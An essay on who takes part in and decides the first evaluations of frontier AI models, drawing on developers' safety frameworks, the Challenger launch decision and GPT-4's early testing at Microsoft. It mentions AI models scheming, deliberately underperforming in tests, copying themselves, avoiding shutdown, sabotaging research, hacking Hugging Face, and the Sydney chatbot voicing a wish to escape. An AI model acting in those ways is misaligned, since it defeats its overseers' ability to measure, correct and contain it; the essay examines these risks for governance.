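# Who should be in the room when a frontier AI model is first evaluated

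## What a first evaluation is and who can take part

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train these models rather than programming each ability individually. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, first so that it predicts text and later, through reinforcement learning, so that it earns high scores on tasks. Developers then have to test the model to find out what it can do and how it behaves when it has tools and some freedom to act.

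The first evaluation is the earliest deliberate testing of a new model's abilities and behaviour, before the developer's staff use it widely. Much of it concerns dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, tracks three: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and the automation of AI research itself. After the results come in, someone makes a go/no-go decision, which is whether to continue to the next stage or pause. A model goes through several such decisions before its public release, and different people are involved in each.

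### From snapshot to release

During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called snapshots or checkpoints, which testers can examine while the run continues. Some of these testers are red teamers, whom the developer asks to make the model fail or cause harm so that it can find weaknesses before others do. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* says that more than 100 outside red teamers worked for several months with snapshots from different stages of GPT-4o's training before OpenAI launched the model in 2024. Testing snapshots gives early warning of problems, but the model will still change after the tests.

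The go/no-go decision at this stage is whether to continue the training run. The idea that safety evidence should settle it is fairly new. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, and added that the company was still working on a framework to codify this. OpenAI had already stopped such runs without that framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release, and a longer hold on the largest planned run. The company cited worrying test results from an unreleased model, Astra, and an incident that summer in which its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

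OpenAI evaluates a model by testing a version that almost never refuses a request, with the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. Automated tests with pass marks fixed in advance come first, and human experts may follow with slower "deep dives". The company treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better way to draw the ability out. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, reports that after a few days of internal testing of Astra, the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical, its highest danger level, for cyberattack. It paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Government agencies and outside safety organisations were to test the model afterwards.

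The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer's own staff and systems use the model, often weeks or months before release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it. At this stage, the developer decides who inside the company may use the model, and with what access to code, networks and data. Anthropic ran a 24-hour test of Claude Mythos Preview at this point, and its August 2026 *Risk Report* has a section on the review process before internal deployment.

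An external evaluator is a person or organisation outside the developer that tests the model or its safeguards. This testing can happen at different stages, so the evaluator may receive an early snapshot or a nearly finished product. The developer decides whether to provide the model and whether to wait for the findings before going on. The findings can affect what the developer does next only if it waits for them.

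Release is the stage the public sees. The developer opens the model to customers and publishes a system card, which reports the tests and the reasons for the decision. A decision not to release can also be very visible. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that Anthropic had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. But a pause on general release limits customers' access and does not by itself settle what happens to a model inside the company.

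### Why the risk can begin before release

In January 2025 the evaluation organisation METR argued that powerful AI, unlike most products, can cause harm well before release. Testing shortly before release makes sense for cars and drugs because they harm few people until they are sold. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* describes three ways a model could cause harm before it has any customers. Thieves may steal the weights and use the model without the developer's safeguards. Employees may secretly misuse it. The model may also pursue goals nobody intended while working as an agent on internal systems, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to other machines.

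A company can stop internal use of a model by switching it off, and can undo a release by closing public access, but once the weights exist, they remain worth stealing even if no one trains or runs the model again. METR therefore asked developers to forecast abilities before training, to secure weights early, and at a minimum to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It considered testing before release necessary but insufficient.

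In April 2025, Stix and colleagues, most of them at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, added an argument about incentives. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest labour, so a model that can do part of their work is worth most inside the company, where it helps build the next model. The leading developer therefore has reason to use its best system internally and perhaps to sell less of it. If that system were scheming, meaning covertly pursuing its own goals, it would be doing so while helping to build its successors. They also feared that a company could accumulate great power this way without outsiders noticing.

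In 2025 this case rested mostly on scenarios, and Stix and colleagues conceded that there was no public evidence either way on how carefully companies checked internal systems. The companies have since moved much closer to accepting it. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic rates catastrophic harm through certain kinds of misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) as unlikely from external use compared with internal use. OpenAI wrote in the same month that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capabilities. The remaining disagreement is over how much a model can do from inside a company and how well its developer can contain it.

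METR's minimum does not cover the risk of the evaluation itself. Testing an agent with tools means using the model. If the model is dangerous enough, the first evaluation is also the first exposure to that danger, and whoever sets up the test environment has already made a safety decision.

Company rules on internal use were uneven in 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, surveyed developers, and the respondents included OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It asked whether external safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment. One company said before, one said after, and one said that only the external tests for situational awareness, scheming and cyberattack had come first. One company had no formal risk management requirements for broad internal deployment, while another applied the same testing effort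 as for external deployment. OpenAI pointed to its *Preparedness Framework*, which requires extra safeguards during development for models at the Critical level. None of its models had reached that level at the time. These are self-reports from a few companies, but they show that in 2025 an external evaluator could be testing a model that the developer's staff were already using widely.

### Five ways of being in the room

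Saying that someone was "in the room" for a first evaluation can mean at least five things:

- running tests: choosing the tasks, setting up the model and its tools, and carrying out the trials;
- seeing raw results: reading transcripts, logs and scores before anyone has summarised them;
- interpreting: judging what the results mean, for example whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test;
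- recommending: advising the decision-maker, with some expectation of a hearing;
- being able to stop the work: having the authority, or the practical means, to halt a run, an internal deployment or a release.

One person can have any of these without the others. An outside red teamer may run tests for months and never learn how the company interpreted the results. A director may have the power to stop a release but see only a summary. The distinction between seeing raw results and interpreting them is especially important because test scores are rarely self-explanatory. OpenAI's framework calls for "holistic judgment" on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and accounts for the possibility that a model deliberately underperforms in tests. Two honest people can read the same transcripts and disagree about what to decide.

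The power to stop work also varies in scope. Under the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August 2026, an automated alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to its safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. This lets staff well below the chief executive stop one activity, but gives them no say over release.

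### What each participant knows and has at stake

The training team knows the model best, including which data went in, which runs went wrong and which odd scores are probably software faults. But its members have spent months on the work, and a pause may make them miss a deadline or lose their allocation of scarce computers. Safety staff know the threat scenarios and the weaknesses of the tests, and their professional standing depends on finding problems. However, their employer decides how many of them there are and where they sit in the organisation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Under either account, OpenAI's management could reorganise the people who test its models.

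Executives have a fuller view than either group of costs, customers, rivals' progress and negotiations with governments. They stand to gain most visibly from a launch, and they would have to answer for a disaster. Directors oversee them from a distance and depend heavily on what executives choose to tell the board. Investors are more distant still. They know the finances and want a return, which a delay would postpone and a catastrophe could destroy, so they have reasons to favor both speed and caution. OpenAI's framework gives them no part in the decision, but they may still influence it through funding or a board seat, and a safety report would not show that influence.

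External evaluators can compare models from different developers and do not need the launch to succeed, but they depend on the developer for access. OpenAI has gone somewhat beyond ordinary access by bringing in embedded evaluators, who work inside the company; its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Government officials have knowledge that no private tester has. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Its *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (February 2025) reports that US and British government institutes had tested two of its models. Officials answer to the public for security, though a government may also want a powerful model for its own purposes.

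### Who recommends and who decides

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which tests it runs, how it must respond to the results and who decides. OpenAI's is the most explicit about roles. Staff compile test results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from different departments. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deep dive. If the model has crossed one, a second report covers the safeguards, and the group recommends deployment, more testing or stronger protection. The chief executive or a designee then decides whether to go ahead. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

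The Safety Advisory Group interprets and recommends, but it cannot stop anything. The chief executive or the designee appoints its members for one-year terms, appoints its chair, and may decide without its participation. The framework states explicitly that the group has no power to "filibuster". This arrangement is defensible because it makes clear who is responsible. But it also leaves the board as the only formal check on a chief executive determined to proceed, and the board enters late and knows least about the tests.

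The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. Its coverage of internal use is narrower. It applies to agents that substantially extend the frontier of capability, and it requires extra safeguards before large-scale use of models with High cyber capability, the level below Critical. A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, meets legal duties in California and the European Union. It allows the company to approve a model for continued development and internal use when the remaining risk is acceptable, and it refers to the older framework for decision roles. When OpenAI (2026) published the new document in May, it called the older framework the foundation of its approach. Under both documents, outside experts "may" contribute but have no right to.

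Anthropic has changed its rules more. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, relies on periodic Risk Reports and provides for external review. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reads version 3 as giving a veto over big capability advances to the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints directors to Anthropic's board. He also thinks the policy is so flexible that it depends on trust in the company. Anthropic says that since April the Trust has been able to request external review of Risk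 Reports and approve the reviewers.

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the policies Google DeepMind and Meta had in force in December 2025 set conditions for halting both development and deployment, while xAI's policy set conditions for halting deployment only. A person still has to judge whether such a condition applies.

| Developer and policy | Development and internal deployment | Release |
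|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Safety Advisory Group recommends; chief executive or designee decides; board can reverse. Covers internal agents that substantially extend the frontier | Same roles, for every frontier model |
| thezvi on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (February 2026) | Veto points on big capability advances: chief science officer, chief executive, board, Long-Term Benefit Trust | No separate release role identified |
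| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0, in METR (December 2025) | Rule only: conditions for halting development | Rule only: conditions for halting deployment |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework, in METR (December 2025) | Rule only: conditions for halting development | Rule only: conditions for halting deployment |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework, in METR (December 2025) | No conditions for halting development listed | Rule only: conditions for halting deployment |

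Astra shows how much discretion such a rule can leave the developer. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI wrote that standard itself. In August 2026 OpenAI could not yet rule out that Astra had reached that level. It paused parts of the work but continued development under tighter controls, although OpenAI says it had treated earlier models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. On September 1 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and described the safeguards for release.

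## The Challenger launch decision of 1986

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on January 28, 1986, and its seven crew members died. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, had advised NASA not to launch. The record of who heard the warning and what they did with it is unusually full for a go/no-go decision, because the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, could demand documents from NASA and question the participants in public.

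Each booster was a stack of segments, with two rubber-like O-rings at every joint. The rings had to seal within a fraction of a second of ignition, or hot gas would burn through the side of the rocket. Engineers called gas getting past a ring "blow-by". The second ring was a backup, but NASA had recognised in 1982 that the backup was unreliable and that a failed joint could destroy the shuttle.

### Thirty-four people on a telephone line

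On the afternoon of January 27, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature in Florida would fall to about 22°F (−6°C) overnight and reach only about 26°F (−3°C) by the planned launch time of 9:38 a.m. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the Kennedy Space Center, asked them to work out a recommendation with Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering. McDonald wanted "an engineering decision, not a program management decision".

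Two managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which ran the booster project, understood Thiokol differently on a short call at 5:45 p.m. Judson Lovingood heard the company ask for a delay, while his superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard it raise questions that needed looking into.

Thirty-four people took part in the main call, which began at 8:45 p.m. Sixteen worked for Marshall, thirteen of them in Alabama and three at Kennedy. The other eighteen worked for Thiokol, fourteen of them in Utah, two in Alabama and two at Kennedy. They spoke by telephone, without video, and used faxed charts, some of them handwritten.

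The engineers argued that cold would stiffen the O-rings and slow them down. Roger Boisjoly, who had inspected used boosters himself, compared it to plugging a crack with a brick instead of a sponge. If the first ring moved too late, gas would get past it, and by then the second might not be able to seal either. His main evidence came from the coldest launch so far, in January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C) by Thiokol's calculation. He had found grease burnt jet black between the rings of two joints, over arcs of 80 and 110 degrees. Lund therefore recommended that NASA not launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

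Someone on the line pointed out that a launch at 75°F (24°C) had also had blow-by. Boisjoly answered that there had been much less of it, but when NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he said he could not. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for Marshall, cited tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F, though in a test device rather than a real joint. He also objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. It is less certain that Mulloy made the best-known remark of the night, asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. He testified that he might have used some of those words but doubted that anyone in Utah had heard them.

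Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster programme at Thiokol, for his recommendation, and Kilminster backed his engineers. Reinartz then asked George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, for his view. Hardy said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not recommend launching against the contractor's advice. By about 10:30 p.m., Thiokol had in effect vetoed the launch.

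### Half an hour off the line

Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted about thirty. Four executives sat with some ten engineers. Jerald Mason, the most senior, opened by saying they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, walked up the table and sketched the joint again. Boisjoly brought out his photographs of the blackened grease. Both stopped when they saw they were making no progress. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

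Only the four executives took part in the final review. Boisjoly testified that nobody polled the engineers or asked them to help write the new conclusions. The executives reasoned that the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the second would seal if the first did not. The second claim relied on the backup ring, which the engineers had spent the evening questioning.

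At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line, said the temperature data were inconclusive, and recommended launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, and Kilminster signed and faxed it. McDonald, who had been arguing with the NASA managers at Kennedy throughout the break, urged them again to wait. They told him the decision was not his concern and that they would pass on his points as advice.

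All the sites had muted their lines during the break, so NASA's staff knew that Thiokol had reconsidered but not how it had reached its new answer. William Lucas, Marshall's director, later testified that he would have objected had he known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight. Reinartz's question was the last chance to tell NASA about their opposition, but an engineer in Utah would have had to contradict his own vice presidents in front of their customer. Boisjoly felt he had already done all he could. The Online Ethics Center records that Robert Ebeling, the engineer who had first raised the alarm that afternoon, said on television ten years later that he should have done more.

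### The officials who never heard

NASA managed the shuttle through four levels. Contractors were at Level IV and Marshall's project managers at Level III. Above them were Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager, and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight. Lovingood had urged Reinartz to warn Aldrich that Thiokol might recommend a delay, but Reinartz testified that he himself decided not to. He and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 p.m., but they talked about bad weather at sea, which threatened the recovery of the used boosters. Mulloy considered the seals a Level III problem that Level III had resolved.

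Moore, Aldrich, the launch director Gene Thomas and the director of Kennedy all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The first three also had not known that Marshall had placed a formal constraint on further launches in 1985, after serious damage to a seal, or that Mulloy had waived it for six flights in a row. Lucas heard of the dispute at 7 p.m. and again at 5 a.m., but he was not in the launch chain. He told neither Aldrich nor Moore, because Reinartz had described the matter as settled.

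Thomas said that with this information he would not have launched below 53°F, and the Commission thought it highly unlikely that fully informed officials would have gone ahead, which may be too generous to them. At 9 a.m. on the day of the launch, Aldrich heard directly from Rockwell, the company that built the orbiter, about heavy ice on the launch pad. Rockwell's representative remembered telling him that the company could not assure that it was safe to fly. Aldrich, who went ahead, remembered hearing of a small extra risk that nobody could quantify, but no request to stop. The ice did not cause the accident, but the exchange suggests that a warning had to reach the right person and also be blunt enough, as Lund's first chart was with its single number.

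Challenger launched at 11:38 a.m. The air had warmed to 36°F (2°C) by then, according to Vice's *Could Better Data Design Have Prevented Challenger*.

### Competing explanations

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself at Marshall's urging, against the views of its engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer". The best evidence is Lund's testimony. He said that in every earlier review Thiokol had defended its claim that the boosters were ready, but that night it found itself trying to prove that they would fail, and could not. Hardy's reaction also made Lund wonder what he had missed.

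Mason denied that the remarks from Marshall had affected him much, and both he and Lund remembered the final review as a calm discussion of engineering. But a customer can shift the burden of proof without anyone feeling bullied. With so little data, whichever side had to prove its case was going to lose. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that five of the seals held even on the day of the accident, so nobody could have proved that they would all fail.

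In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the launch a mistake rather than misconduct. She had expected to find that managers broke safety rules to keep to a schedule, and *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how the archive changed her mind. Members of the Commission thought Mulloy had used waivers to ignore the launch constraint, but under NASA's procedures a waiver was a signed record that engineers had done an extra review and justified an exception. The phrase "acceptable risk", which shocked Feynman when he saw it on the booster charts, also appeared on charts for other parts of the shuttle, because the rules required engineers to judge whether the remaining risks were acceptable.

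The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the pattern behind the launch decision the normalization of deviance. After a flight, engineers would find O-ring damage that the design did not allow for, treat it as a sign of danger, then analyse it and reclassify it as acceptable. If the next flight succeeded, that decision became the precedent for accepting a little more damage. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves written the analyses that accepted earlier damage. Senior reviewers did not interrupt the pattern, partly because they saw little of the evidence. A day-long argument at the lowest level was reduced to two pages and ten minutes by the time it reached the top review.

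Vaughan also disputes the picture of engineers united against managers. She writes that, of the fifteen working engineers on the call, the Commission heard only from the seven who had opposed the launch. Boisjoly testified that nobody in the Utah room had spoken in favour of it. Both accounts can be true, because nobody took a vote and others could not tell whether an engineer kept quiet because he agreed or because he had given up.

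Vaughan's account explains very well why a booster with a known seal problem was on the launch pad at all. It is less convincing about the last night, when she thinks the same habits led people to accept one more anomaly, the cold. Engineers who had accepted earlier damage refused to accept the cold, and their executives supported them until NASA, their customer, objected. When Vaughan sent her manuscript to the participants, Boisjoly complained that she made them "sound like puppets".

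A third explanation is that Thiokol presented its data badly. Edward Tufte, who writes on the visual display of data, argued in his book *Visual Explanations* that Thiokol's thirteen charts never showed temperature and damage together for all the flights. They left out 92% of the temperature data, including every flight without damage, and those flights were needed to tell whether temperature mattered. Tufte drew a scatterplot in which damage rises as temperature falls, and claimed that nobody who saw it would have dared to launch.

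Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Boisjoly, reply that the engineers did not have those data. In September 1985 Boisjoly had asked for past launch temperatures and other information, but he received nothing. They also say Tufte plotted the wrong things. His vertical axis scores overall damage to the O-rings, but the engineers feared blow-by. His horizontal axis mixes air temperatures with O-ring temperatures, which could differ by more than ten degrees. The engineers had calculated O-ring temperatures for only two flights with blow-by, and their test results conflicted. In a simple bench test, an O-ring lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for more than ten minutes at 50°F. But the seals held in four full-size boosters fired on the ground with O-rings at 47 to 50°F.

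Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but the reply is persuasive on the central point. Tufte shows the chart that someone with all the data could have drawn, but the engineers arguing against the launch that night did not have all of it. The managers demanding proof belonged to the organisation that had left the engineers' request unanswered. Robison and colleagues concede that two flights are a weak basis for a general conclusion. They argue that engineers who do not understand a fault should stay within the conditions they have already tested, and that the managers' standard of proof made this caution a losing argument.

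### Columbia and the independent technical authority

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of the shuttle Columbia 81.7 seconds after launch. On February 1 the damaged wing failed during re-entry, and all seven astronauts died. NASA's staff had two weeks between the strike and re-entry to find out how bad the damage was.

According to a NASA case study (2013), the chair of the group that reviewed launch photographs wanted military images of Columbia's wing but could not order them. He asked Wayne Hale, a launch manager with the right security clearance, who agreed to pursue the request. Shuttle managers cancelled the request after failing to trace a formal requirement for the images. The engineers analysing the strike on the wing reported to an evaluation room, whose managers forwarded what they considered important to the Mission Management Team, who could act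 on it, NASA managers explained in a briefing published by SpaceRef. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been difficult but feasible if managers had established the damage before the seventh day of the flight.

The Board found that NASA's safety staff had been largely silent, despite an earlier reform meant to prevent that. The Rogers Commission had asked for an independent safety office with direct authority. NASA set up the office in July 1986 but did not give it that authority. Safety staff at the field centres still got most of their money from the programmes they were supposed to check. Researchers have since studied this kind of dependence in experiments with auditors.

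The Board therefore recommended a separate Technical Engineering Authority that would set technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly, verify launch readiness independently, and have sole power to grant waivers. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Board member Stephen Turcotte explained the reason in an article by Warwick, saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Under this arrangement, Mulloy could not have waived the constraint on the boosters he managed.

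The Board also saw the normalization of deviance in NASA's growing tolerance of foam strikes. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that Vaughan largely wrote that chapter herself, so it is weaker support for her theory than it looks. The recommendation holds up without her theory because it rests on the simpler finding that the people checking the shuttle depended on the people flying it.

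### How a launch differs from a model test

Nobody could stop the shuttle's boosters once they had ignited. Before then, a delay would have done little harm, and Thiokol first suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon. Developers can interrupt a model test and run it again, so a single wrong decision is less likely to be final. But they have no equivalent of the safe hours before ignition, because a model can already do harm during the test.

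The evidence differs as well. NASA had flown the same booster design 24 times, and engineers could take the recovered joints apart and look at the grease. A new AI model may have abilities that its predecessors lacked, and it may deliberately underperform in a test.

NASA needed the agreement of a separate organisation, Thiokol, which had to certify in writing that its boosters were ready. Hardy told Thiokol that he would not recommend launching over its objection, but Thiokol's executives withdrew the objection within the hour. An AI developer, by contrast, builds the model, tests it and approves its use, and OpenAI's frameworks give outside experts no comparable power to hold back a model.

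## GPT-4 in 2022 and 2023: Microsoft, the board and the first outside testers

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, in March 2023. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had been working with versions of it for months. Microsoft supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained its models and was building GPT-4 into its search engine, Bing. The two companies shared a safety board that was supposed to review new models before release.

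The case is unusually well documented for an AI company's internal decisions. Former employees have spoken to reporters, and in the spring of 2026 several participants testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, xAI.

| When | Who | What they saw | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| August or September 2022 | Bill Gates, Microsoft's technology chief and some researchers | A demonstration built around a biology exam | No safety decision; Microsoft could withhold money and computers |
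| About six months before release | Some 50 outside experts | Early versions, which they tried to make fail | Nothing |
| Same period | Alignment Research Center | Early versions, tested for the ability to act independently | Nothing |
| Late 2022 | Bing users in India | A chatbot that some of them found strange | Nothing, beyond complaining |
| Before release | Joint safety board | Documents from both companies' staff | Unclear |

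### Investor, supplier and customer

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had made the case for the deal in a memo, which GeekWire describes from the trial evidence. Scott wrote that without OpenAI, gaps in experience and talent would make Microsoft's own AI programme slow and risky. He also wanted a very demanding customer for Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, because serving one would show Microsoft what infrastructure to build. Google already had such a customer in its own AI work. Within six months of the deal, the two companies had built their first AI supercomputer, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3.

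Microsoft eventually committed $13 billion to OpenAI. The Mendocino Voice (2026), which covered the trial, reports that $10 billion of this came in a 2023 transaction that also increased Microsoft's claim on OpenAI's future revenue. Microsoft therefore saw early versions of GPT-4 in the months before it made by far its largest investment in the company.

Microsoft cared about GPT-4's release date because it was waiting to use the model in a product. An investor that only held shares would want the company to do well over several years, and might not care much whether a given model came out in February or June.

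### A biology exam for Bill Gates

Gates describes the demonstration in his essay *The Age of AI has Begun*, republished by SHRM, an association of personnel managers. He had been meeting OpenAI's team since 2016. In mid-2022 he challenged them to train an AI to pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American pupils take for university credit, without training it on the specific questions. He chose biology because the exam tests critical thinking as well as facts, and he expected the work to take two or three years.

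When Gates met them again in September, the model got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right and then wrote what he considered outstanding answers to six more. Business Insider, reporting what Gates said on his podcast, puts the test in August and says the model earned the highest possible score. Either date is about half a year before release.

Gates co-founded Microsoft but held no office there by 2022. A trial document reproduced in *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026) describes him as no longer a director or the largest shareholder, but still a trusted adviser to the company's senior technical leaders. According to the document, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, suggested the gathering, and the guests included Scott and a handful of top researchers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the demonstration. Gates had long wanted a good AI assistant but doubted that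 large language models were the way to build one.

The guest of honour had little formal power. Scott probably mattered more to what happened next, because he had argued for the original investment and helped run the company that was about to put GPT-4 into a product.

The exam was a stricter test than most product demonstrations because Gates had picked the subject, and multiple-choice questions leave a presenter little room to make the result look better than it was. Still, OpenAI had known the task for months, and in Gates's account nobody was trying to make the model fail. A demonstration like this shows that a model can do something impressive, but not how it behaves when a user argues with it for two hours or asks it for something dangerous.

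For Microsoft, the score of 59 out of 60 was mainly a reason to invest more. A different audience would have read it differently, because a model that knows this much biology might also help someone carry out a dangerous experiment. Around that time, OpenAI was asking outside biologists to find out whether it would.

### The outside testers

OpenAI gave about 50 outside experts access to GPT-4 over roughly six months. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023) describes those who worked on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many researchers posted attempts to extract dangerous information from it, but most used a public version. OpenAI had already trained that version on human ratings of its answers, which among other things teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.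 The recruited experts worked with earlier versions of GPT-4, so they had a better chance of learning what the model could do before OpenAI trained it to refuse.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested for a different danger: whether GPT-4 could act on its own in the world by acquiring money or computing power, copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The evaluators found that it could not do so effectively. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, however, they could not fine-tune the model, meaning train it further for the tasks they were testing, and the version they tested was worse at solving some kinds of problems than the one OpenAI released.

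These testers did most of what people normally mean by "evaluation". OpenAI could use their findings to train the model to refuse requests it had previously answered. They had no vote on whether to release it, and OpenAI noted in its system card that taking part did not mean endorsing the company's deployment plans. Six months was also much more time than developers gave outside testers of several later models.

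### A safety board shared by two companies

The Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft ran together, came closer than any other body to having a vote. The fullest official description of it is in a statement that Microsoft (2023) sent to the British government in October 2023, before an international summit on AI safety. The companies set up the board's processes in 2021, well before any law required such a review.

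The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or before either company put it into a product. Staff from both companies then prepared detailed documents on how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, including the results of adversarial tests and, where appropriate, outside evaluations. The board reviewed these documents and the model's capabilities. Afterwards Microsoft ran a separate safety review of the finished product, where it could add safeguards such as content filters and check that they worked. Microsoft said the joint process had covered several frontier models, including GPT-4.

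This design was promising because two organisations with different staff would look at the same evidence, much as NASA needed a written statement from Thiokol before it could launch the shuttle. But Microsoft left out details that the value of the process depends on. In its description, it does not name the board's members or explain what would happen if one company wanted to go ahead and the other objected, or whether a small trial on real users counted as a release.

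Microsoft identified Brad Smith, its president, and Kevin Scott as the leaders of its Responsible AI Council, which brings executives together for difficult decisions about AI. Scott had proposed the investment, attended the demonstration and helped to lead the council that weighed the risks. Large companies often combine roles like this, and an executive who understands the technology is useful on a safety council, but the overlap made Microsoft's review less separate from its commercial plans than it might appear on an organisation chart.

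### The test in India

In February 2023 Microsoft released a new version of Bing with a built-in chatbot to a limited set of users. The journalist Kevin Roose soon published a conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, said it wanted to escape the search engine, and declared its love for him. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have met the chatbot months earlier. Al-Sibai credits the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus with drawing attention to the evidence, which dated the trial to late 2022 and suggested it had run into serious problems (*Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*).

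Semafor reported that Microsoft did not at first disclose the Indian trial. Smith said that the company had thoroughly assessed the technology before releasing it, and Microsoft later described several rounds of red teaming, some by people trying to break the chatbot and some by people using it normally. Microsoft may have tested the product extensively and still failed to act on complaints from the trial. Scott defended testing in the open on the grounds that some problems emerge only when the public uses a system. But the Indian trial seems to have exposed the problem before the wider launch, which weakens that defence.

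It took longer to establish which model the Indian users had been talking to. In June 2024 the New York Times published an account by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI. He said that some OpenAI employees believed the new Bing contained an unreleased version of GPT-4, and that he had been told Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval for the trial. When the board found out, through reports that Bing was behaving strangely, it did nothing to stop Microsoft from extending the rollout.

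A Microsoft spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied this. He said the Indian trial had used no OpenAI model, and that when Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it. The mention of a predecessor is odd, because Microsoft had told the British government that the joint board's processes dated from 2021 and had covered GPT-4.

Microsoft later reversed its denial and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, but sources disagree about when. A later version of the same article, reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2024), says that Shaw "initially" denied the claims, so Microsoft had probably changed its answer by then. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet summarising a New Yorker investigation of April 2026, dates the reversal to 2026, after the investigation appeared.

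The New Yorker's account, as Madhyamam summarises it, is also harsher on Microsoft than Kokotajlo's. Microsoft reportedly went ahead with the trial against OpenAI's advice, without clearance and without telling OpenAI's leadership. Somebody at OpenAI must have known of the plan to have advised against it, but staff may have objected to a proposal and then heard nothing when Microsoft carried it out.

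Other reporting also suggests that OpenAI was the more cautious partner on Bing. In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported, as summarised by Lokmat Times (2023), that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to move slowly in adding GPT-4 to Bing, because reducing its inaccurate and strange answers might take time. Microsoft went ahead, and seems not to have waited for OpenAI to agree, whereas NASA launched Challenger only after Thiokol withdrew its objection.

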